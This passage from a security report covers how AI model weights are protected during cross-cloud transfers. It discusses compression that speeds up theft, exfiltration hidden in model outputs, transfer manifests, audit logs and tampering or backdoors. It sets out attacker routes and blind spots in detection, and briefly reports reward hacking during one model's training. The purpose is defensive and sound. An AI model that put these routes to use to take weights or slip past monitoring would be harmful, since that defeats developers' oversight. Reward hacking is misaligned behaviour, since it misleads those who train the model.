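|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5 |
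| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 |

The paper's main claim of 16 times compression with almost no loss comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, where the true ratio is nearer 14. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11 times compression. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens of training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, which may explain part of the gap.

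The paper also suggests that compression of 100 times or more might be possible. Its highest figure is 160 times, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. For that figure, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test the model's answers, so it does not show that the model still works at that ratio. The measurements do hint that larger models are easier to compress. Even the 16-times figure is uncertain for frontier models, because the largest model whose answers the researchers tested is more than a hundred times smaller than a trillion-parameter one.

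If the ratio of 16 does hold, the 2 TB model shrinks to 125 GB. Under the 10 Mbps cap, the theft then takes

1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A company with a 10 per cent chance of spotting the thief each day would catch the full-size theft 86 per cent of the time, but the compressed one only about 11 per cent. To make the compressed theft take 18.5 days as well, it would have to lower the cap to about 0.6 Mbps, which may be too little for ordinary logs. Compression also makes the margin on the fast route matter more, because a compressed copy is too big for a margin of 20 GB but would fit in a 10 per cent margin, which is 200 GB.

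The thief has to compress the weights before sending them, usually on the machines that hold them. Brown and colleagues leave compression out of their time estimates and acknowledge that a defender might detect it.

They also tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make a model harder to compress. In their test it raised the cost of compression by 3 to 10 per cent, which would add less than three hours to a 28-hour theft.
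- A serving machine can regularly rewrite its weights in an equivalent form, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers managed to undo this cheaply for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model was much harder.
- A forensic watermark hides a short record in the weights, such as the time and the data centre. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training.

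Brown and colleagues favour the watermark. A developer with six hosts could mark each host's copy differently, so the mark in a leaked model would show which host to investigate, but this wouldn't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Heavy compression might also damage it.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A serving network can't have a 10 Mbps cap, because it has to send answers to users. Brown and colleagues assume a service with about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day. That comes to about 3 TB a day, which is more than the model's 2 TB.

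The company can inspect this traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer. A thief who controls the serving machines may then try steganography, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking content. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues studied, the thief also has many customer accounts and uses them to collect the hidden pieces. They estimate the time in days as

(model size × compression ratio) ÷ (data per user per day × number of accounts × hidden share).

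The paper's example model has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 TB. The thief has at most 200,000 accounts and can use at most a tenth of each answer for hidden data. The table applies these upper limits to the full model and to a copy 32 times smaller.

| What each account receives daily | Full model | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
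| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. For a text service, compressing the weights then raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent.

These figures are rough and mostly favour the thief. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every duration in the table would be a hundred times longer. The small Qwen model also could not take a ratio of 32 without a clear drop in quality. The estimates use a fixed chance of detection, although a thief who sends more data each day is presumably easier to spot.

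The type of output makes a bigger difference than compression. A developer can therefore keep the language model on separate machines from those that produce speech, images and video. If only text can leave the language model's machines, the top row of the table applies even when customers are watching video. Brown and colleagues recommend this separation, along with Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to limit upload rates to what customers need and to compress the model's outputs.

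Another defence is to check that the answers came from the model. This method, called inference verification (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025), makes it harder to hide data in the answers, a technique known as steganography. In principle, a trusted machine can run the model again on a sample of the same questions and compare the results. If a thief has chosen certain words to carry hidden data, some will be words the model was unlikely to produce.

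The comparison can't be exact, because models usually generate text partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. Two runs may therefore differ even without tampering, and a careful thief could hide a little data within that variation. But the theft takes longer as the share of output that carries hidden data shrinks. If verification cut that share from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a theft that takes 188 days would take more than 50 years.

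When a developer uses several hosts, the host being checked should not control the trusted machine. The trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, which adds one more place to protect. The developer could use a machine in a cloud that already has the model, but would then have to send a sample of users' questions and answers there.

### Reinforcement learning spread over several sites

Alarms based on volume work best when large transfers are rare, but reinforcement learning can make such transfers routine. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

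Generating the model's attempts takes a lot of computing and doesn't have to happen on the machines that run the training software, so a developer can train in one cloud and generate attempts in another. But the generating machines need the new weights regularly, or they keep producing attempts from an outdated model.

Suppose the developer sends the full 2 TB to one other site every hour, an assumed interval. The link carries

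24 × 2 TB = 48 TB a day,

or about 4.4 Gbps on average. A stolen full copy would add about 4 per cent to a day's traffic. A copy compressed 16 times would add about a quarter of 1 per cent, and a single failed update that the system had to send again could easily cause a larger change. An alarm on the daily total would either miss the theft or go off constantly.

The developer might send only the changes. If each update were 20 GB, again an assumed figure, the daily total would be 480 GB, and a theft of 2 TB would stand out immediately. But a compressed copy of 125 GB would be only about the size of six updates. Sending only the changes would also let a thief who already has a full copy keep it current by stealing the much smaller updates.

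A better alarm checks each transfer separately. Hourly updates should produce 24 transfers a day to one destination, all nearly the same size. A 25th transfer, or one that is 125 GB too large, is suspicious even though it barely affects the total. The developer can compare each transfer with what it has approved.

The generating site can also cap its outgoing traffic at a low rate, because it receives weights but sends back only the attempts and their scores. If it produces 10 billion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, that is 40 GB a day, or an average of 3.7 Mbps. A 10 Mbps cap would leave enough room for this traffic, and a thief at that site would need the same 18.5 days to send out a full copy of the weights, or 28 hours for a compressed one.

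This advantage disappears if a single training run spans both clouds, because each cloud then has to send the other large updates and neither can have a low cap on outgoing data.

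## Approving, recording and checking each transfer

A company can spot an unapproved transfer only if it knows which transfers it approved. It can record each approval in a transfer manifest, a signed list of the files to be transferred, with their sizes, hashes and destination. Programs in both clouds can check the files against the manifest, and the company can later compare the manifest with both clouds' logs. These checks catch mistakes and many thefts on the approved route, but an administrator in either cloud may be able to take the weights by another route.

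### A worked route from AWS to Google

The following route combines controls that cloud providers and Anthropic have documented. It does not describe any particular company's system, and a developer would have to write some of the software itself. Suppose the company wants to send a 2 TB checkpoint, stored as 40 files of 50 GB each, from AWS to Google:

1. An engineer files a release request that names the checkpoint, the Google bucket and the reason. The request system takes the files' hashes from a record that the training job made when it saved them.
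2. Two other people review the request and approve it, each with a physical security key.
3. Both approvers sign the manifest, using keys that the approval system cannot copy.
4. In an AWS account used for nothing else, an encrypting job gets permission to read those 40 files. It checks them against the manifest, encrypts them and writes the results to a delivery bucket.
5. A copying job in the same account obtains a short-lived, write-only Google credential and sends the encrypted files over the private link to an arrivals bucket.
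6. A receiving program at Google compares the files with the manifest. It moves matching files to the serving bucket, rejects everything else and alerts the security team.
7. The copying job's credential expires, and the company withdraws the encrypting job's permission to read the checkpoint.
8. The company deletes the staging copies in the delivery and arrivals buckets.

A manifest could look like this, with only the first of its 40 files shown:

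```json
{
  "manifest": "0412",
  "expires": "2026-12-15T18:00:00Z",
  "destination": "google-arrivals",
  "files": [
    {
      "name": "0412/part-01",
      "bytes": 50000000000,
      "sha256": "9f2c..."
    }
  ]
}
```

Encryption changes the size and hash of each file, so the receiving program can't check the encrypted files against this list. The encrypting job signs a supplement that gives the manifest's number and the new sizes and hashes. If encryption adds a typical 28 bytes to each file, the supplement lists the first file as 50,000,000,028 bytes. After decrypting the files, the serving machine checks them against the original hashes.

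The receiving program checks the manifest's number and expiry time, and refuses a manifest that it has already processed or that has expired. This prevents somebody from resending an old model under an approval that was once valid.

The company should delete the staging copies only after the receiving program has confirmed every hash. If an AWS bucket keeps old versions, an ordinary deletion hides the file but leaves its contents in place. Google's buckets keep deleted files for seven days by default. The company can turn off both features for its staging buckets.

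### What Anthropic has published about two-person approval

Anthropic described a system called two-party control when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic argued that these controls make a thief who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights, and leave the security team with less access to monitor.

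This description covers employees, but a transfer job can read a checkpoint without an employee requesting access. Anthropic does not explain whether a second person approves what its automated jobs do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing weights or customer data. Some automated accounts probably still have such access, so anyone who can edit the jobs that use them may be able to bypass approval. Anthropic reduces this risk somewhat by requiring cryptographically signed code changes and extra reviews of some changes in the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure.

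Anthropic has since published less detail. Its February 2026 risk report has only one sentence on two-party control, about a second employee approving access requests, and Anthropic redacted further material for public safety. In 2025, it had listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Outsiders can't tell which exceptions remain, or whether the second employee sees where a checkpoint is going.

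Anthropic also requires third parties that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments, integrity checks and audit logs. It has not described how it verifies that they do.

### Which reads each cloud records

By default, CloudTrail, AWS's main log of requests, records changes to a bucket's settings but not reads or writes of individual files, according to AWS's *WKLD.07*, which advises customers to log those reads and writes too for buckets that contain sensitive data. AWS's *Logging data events* warns that this costs extra, but a bucket with 40 files generates so few records that the cost hardly matters.

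| Provider | Logs that can record file reads | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail data events, or S3 server access logs | No |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs, or Cloud Storage usage logs | No |
| Azure | Storage resource logs in Azure Monitor | No |

If the company turns these logs on only after a theft, it will have no record of who read the files earlier. It should turn them on in advance, read a harmless test file in each cloud and check that the reads appear in the logs.

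The company can compare the logs by file name first. If each name begins with the manifest number, the company can match every read at AWS with a write at Google. It then checks the number of bytes in each request or stored file against the supplement.

Matching times is less exact. CloudTrail records when a request finished, using the clock of the AWS machine that handled it, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. A 50 GB file takes 40 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, so a log that recorded the start of the request would differ from CloudTrail by at least that much. The company can run a test transfer to measure the normal gap between the two clouds' recorded times. CloudTrail records appear in no particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, so the company also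 has to sort them.

### One theft that shows and one that does not

In the table, the copying job starts at 14:00 and finishes at about 14:27. Sizes leave out the few bytes that encryption adds.

| Record | A thief reads one file again | A thief copies files from the machine's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 40 files, 2,000 GB | 40 files, 2,000 GB |
| Reads at AWS | 41 reads, 2,050 GB | 40 reads, 2,000 GB |
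| Writes at Google | 40 writes, 2,000 GB | 40 writes, 2,000 GB |

In the first case, CloudTrail shows a second read of `part-17` at 14:52. This is unlikely to be a retry, because the first read was complete and Google had stored the file by 14:28. Someone has probably used the copying job's access to take an encrypted piece of the model. The company should disable that access and investigate, even though the thief doesn't have the key.

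In the second case, a thief who controls the copying machine duplicates each file as it passes through. This adds no requests to the storage logs, so every number matches. A meter outside the machine would detect the duplicate if it left by the fast route. If someone has opened a route that bypasses the meter, none of these records would show the theft.

Copying software can also make the comparison less precise by reading a large file in several parts. A user on AWS re:Post who tried this found that neither CloudTrail nor the server access logs recorded which part of a file each request had read (*How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*). The company would still see an extra 50 GB in the total, but might not know whether the thief had taken one whole file or parts of several. Reading each file in a single request avoids this problem.

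Reads are more frequent at the serving end. If Google's machines load the model's 40 files 200 times in a week, the log should contain 8,000 reads. A thief who downloads every file once raises that to 8,040, which the company will notice only if it also knows how many times the machines loaded the model.

### Keeping the records out of an attacker's reach

An administrator who can steal a checkpoint may also be able to turn off the log or delete its records. CloudTrail Lake, AWS's service for storing and searching log records, can accept events from outside AWS. The AI company could use it to keep Google's records beside Amazon's, but then an AWS administrator might be able to alter both. It would be safer to send both sets to storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes, and to have that storage run by people who administer neither cloud.

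No single setting should disable both a control and its log. At Anthropic, one setting disabled the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests for all traffic from its human-feedback contractors. According to rud.is, the same setting stopped Anthropic from logging what those classifiers would have flagged, and this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting that skipped both the manifest check and its log entry could similarly hide unapproved transfers. The company can guard against this by raising an alarm when expected records are missing.

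Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. thezvi, who quotes the plan from the August 2026 risk report, thinks Anthropic is not close to completing the set of goals that includes it.

### An inventory of copies

To withdraw a model from a provider, the company has to know where every copy is. Each completed manifest can create an entry in an inventory that records:

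- the checkpoint's hash and the manifest number
- the provider, region and bucket
- the master key that protects the copy
- the machines that have received the data key
- the person responsible for the copy, and the date it should be deleted

Anthropic's published list of models and the platforms that offer them doesn't show how many copies of the weights exist or where they are, though Anthropic may keep a more detailed list internally.

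Some copies are made without a formal transfer. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that she expected developers to move them into data centres. The company can search its storage accounts for large files with no inventory entry, but this won't find a copy on a laptop or in an account the provider operates. For a platform such as Bedrock, the company has to rely on the provider's reports.

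### Withdrawing a checkpoint from one provider

A company might withdraw a checkpoint because a contract has ended, a newer model has replaced it or someone has found a fault. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. Anthropic does not report sending checkpoints from those days to another cloud, but a developer that had sent such checkpoints would need to recall them.

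To withdraw a checkpoint from Google, the company first sends users' requests to machines elsewhere and blocks further deliveries. It then shuts down the Google machines that have loaded the model, because deleting the stored files doesn't clear the machines' memory. Finally, it disables the master key for Google's copy and deletes the stored files, old versions and backups. If the company uses a separate key for each checkpoint at each host, disabling one doesn't affect other models or providers.

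The logs can help confirm that the files were deleted. Google's logs should show the deletions and no later reads. On AWS, a request that deletes many files at once also produces a record of each deletion, which the company can match against its inventory. A deletion record doesn't prove that no other copy exists, so the company should keep watching for attempts to use the disabled key.

### A tampered checkpoint is also a breach

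An attacker can do harm without stealing a model. Changing some of the weights might make the model less capable or add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. The file could stay the same size. Thiergart warned that covert sabotage can be very hard to detect and might reduce a model's performance only gradually.

RAND's study of weight theft does not cover model integrity, though RAND considers it important. A company could therefore meet one of RAND's security levels and still have weak protection against tampering.

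The serving machine uses the hashes in the manifest to detect changes made to files during or after the transfer between clouds. If an attacker changes even one number in a file after the training job has recorded its hash, the serving machine computes a different hash and refuses to load the file. The serving software has to make this check itself, because a check in the arrivals bucket wouldn't detect a later change in the serving bucket.

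A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the company approved. If someone tampers with the weights before the training job records their hash, the altered file will pass every later check. The company can reduce this risk by comparing the manifest's hashes with those of the checkpoint that its safety testers examined. Otherwise, an insider might release a different version from the one the testers approved. Even if the hashes match, the tests might have missed a well-hidden backdoor.

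### Four attackers on the route

**If a thief steals a researcher's login**, they can file a release request but need two other people to approve it, so step 2 should stop the theft. This depends on the approvers asking the researcher about an unexpected request, preferably in person or by phone. If both approve without asking, the fixed destination still prevents the thief from sending the checkpoint to a personal account. But if the researcher can already read the weights for everyday work, the thief doesn't need a release request, so none of the route's steps apply. The egress cap and other controls on the training network then have to stop or slow the theft.

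None of these steps stops a rogue AWS administrator who can change both permissions and network routes. The administrator can read the original, unencrypted checkpoint and send it out by a route other than the approved transfer. Requiring a second person to approve changes to permissions or routes would help, and the separate logs may reveal the theft afterwards.

At Google, encryption stops an administrator who can only copy stored files. An administrator who can run a program as the serving job also gets the data key, unless the key service releases keys only to attested software. The company's approvals also don't restrict the cloud provider's own staff.

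The effect of a compromised transfer job depends on which job the attacker controls. The copying job handles only encrypted files, so step 4 prevents the attacker from reading them. If the attacker alters a file, the receiving program rejects it in step 6.

The encrypting job is more dangerous because it handles readable weights and the data key. It has no route to the internet, so an attacker who controls only this job cannot send the weights out directly. But the attacker could hide the 32-byte data key in the encrypted files, and an accomplice who obtained those files could then read the model. An attacker who controls both jobs may need only one unguarded network route to send the weights out. The company should therefore run the two jobs on separate machines and allow different people to change each one.

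If the approval system holds the signing keys, an attacker who compromises it can approve any checkpoint and sign a valid manifest. The network route and Google's bucket permissions still limit where the files can go, so the attacker can send an unreleased model to the serving cloud but can't add a new destination. If the system can also grant people direct access to weights, the attacker can steal them without using the transfer route, and the route's controls won't stop the theft.

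In the worked route, the approvers hold the signing keys, so the attacker can't forge a manifest in step 3. The attacker can still show them a harmless request on screen while asking them to sign a different one. To prevent this, each approver needs a separate program that displays the actual manifest before signing it.

### Can approval keep up with hourly updates?

Reinforcement learning can require a new copy of the weights every hour. For six sites, that means 144 transfers a day, or 288 decisions if two people must approve each transfer. People who approve almost identical requests all day are unlikely to examine each one carefully.

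Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asks employees to approve commands. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged their review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was probably because almost every command is harmless, which makes employees less cautious. Most employees also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

Specialist reviewers can fall behind too. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks it trains its models on) faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Neither example involves weight transfers, but both suggest that asking people to approve more requests can make each approval less reliable.

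The company can instead use standing approvals. Two people might approve the following rule once a week:

> For seven days, the training job may send one update an hour, no larger than 20 GB, to the arrivals bucket at one named site.

Software checks each update against the rule and automatically signs its manifest if it complies. A different destination, a larger file or a second update in the same hour needs manual approval. With a separate rule for each of the six sites, the approvers review six requests a week instead of 1,008, so they have time to question an unusual one.

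The standing approval is reasonably safe because its destination is fixed. An attacker who takes over the training job can't use it to send weights to a personal account, but can send harmful updates to the approved site. The company should therefore keep two-person approval for any checkpoint that will serve the public. Harmful updates could still affect the model's training in the meantime.

A standing approval should also expire if nobody renews it. That may occasionally interrupt training, but a developer can decide to accept that. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.
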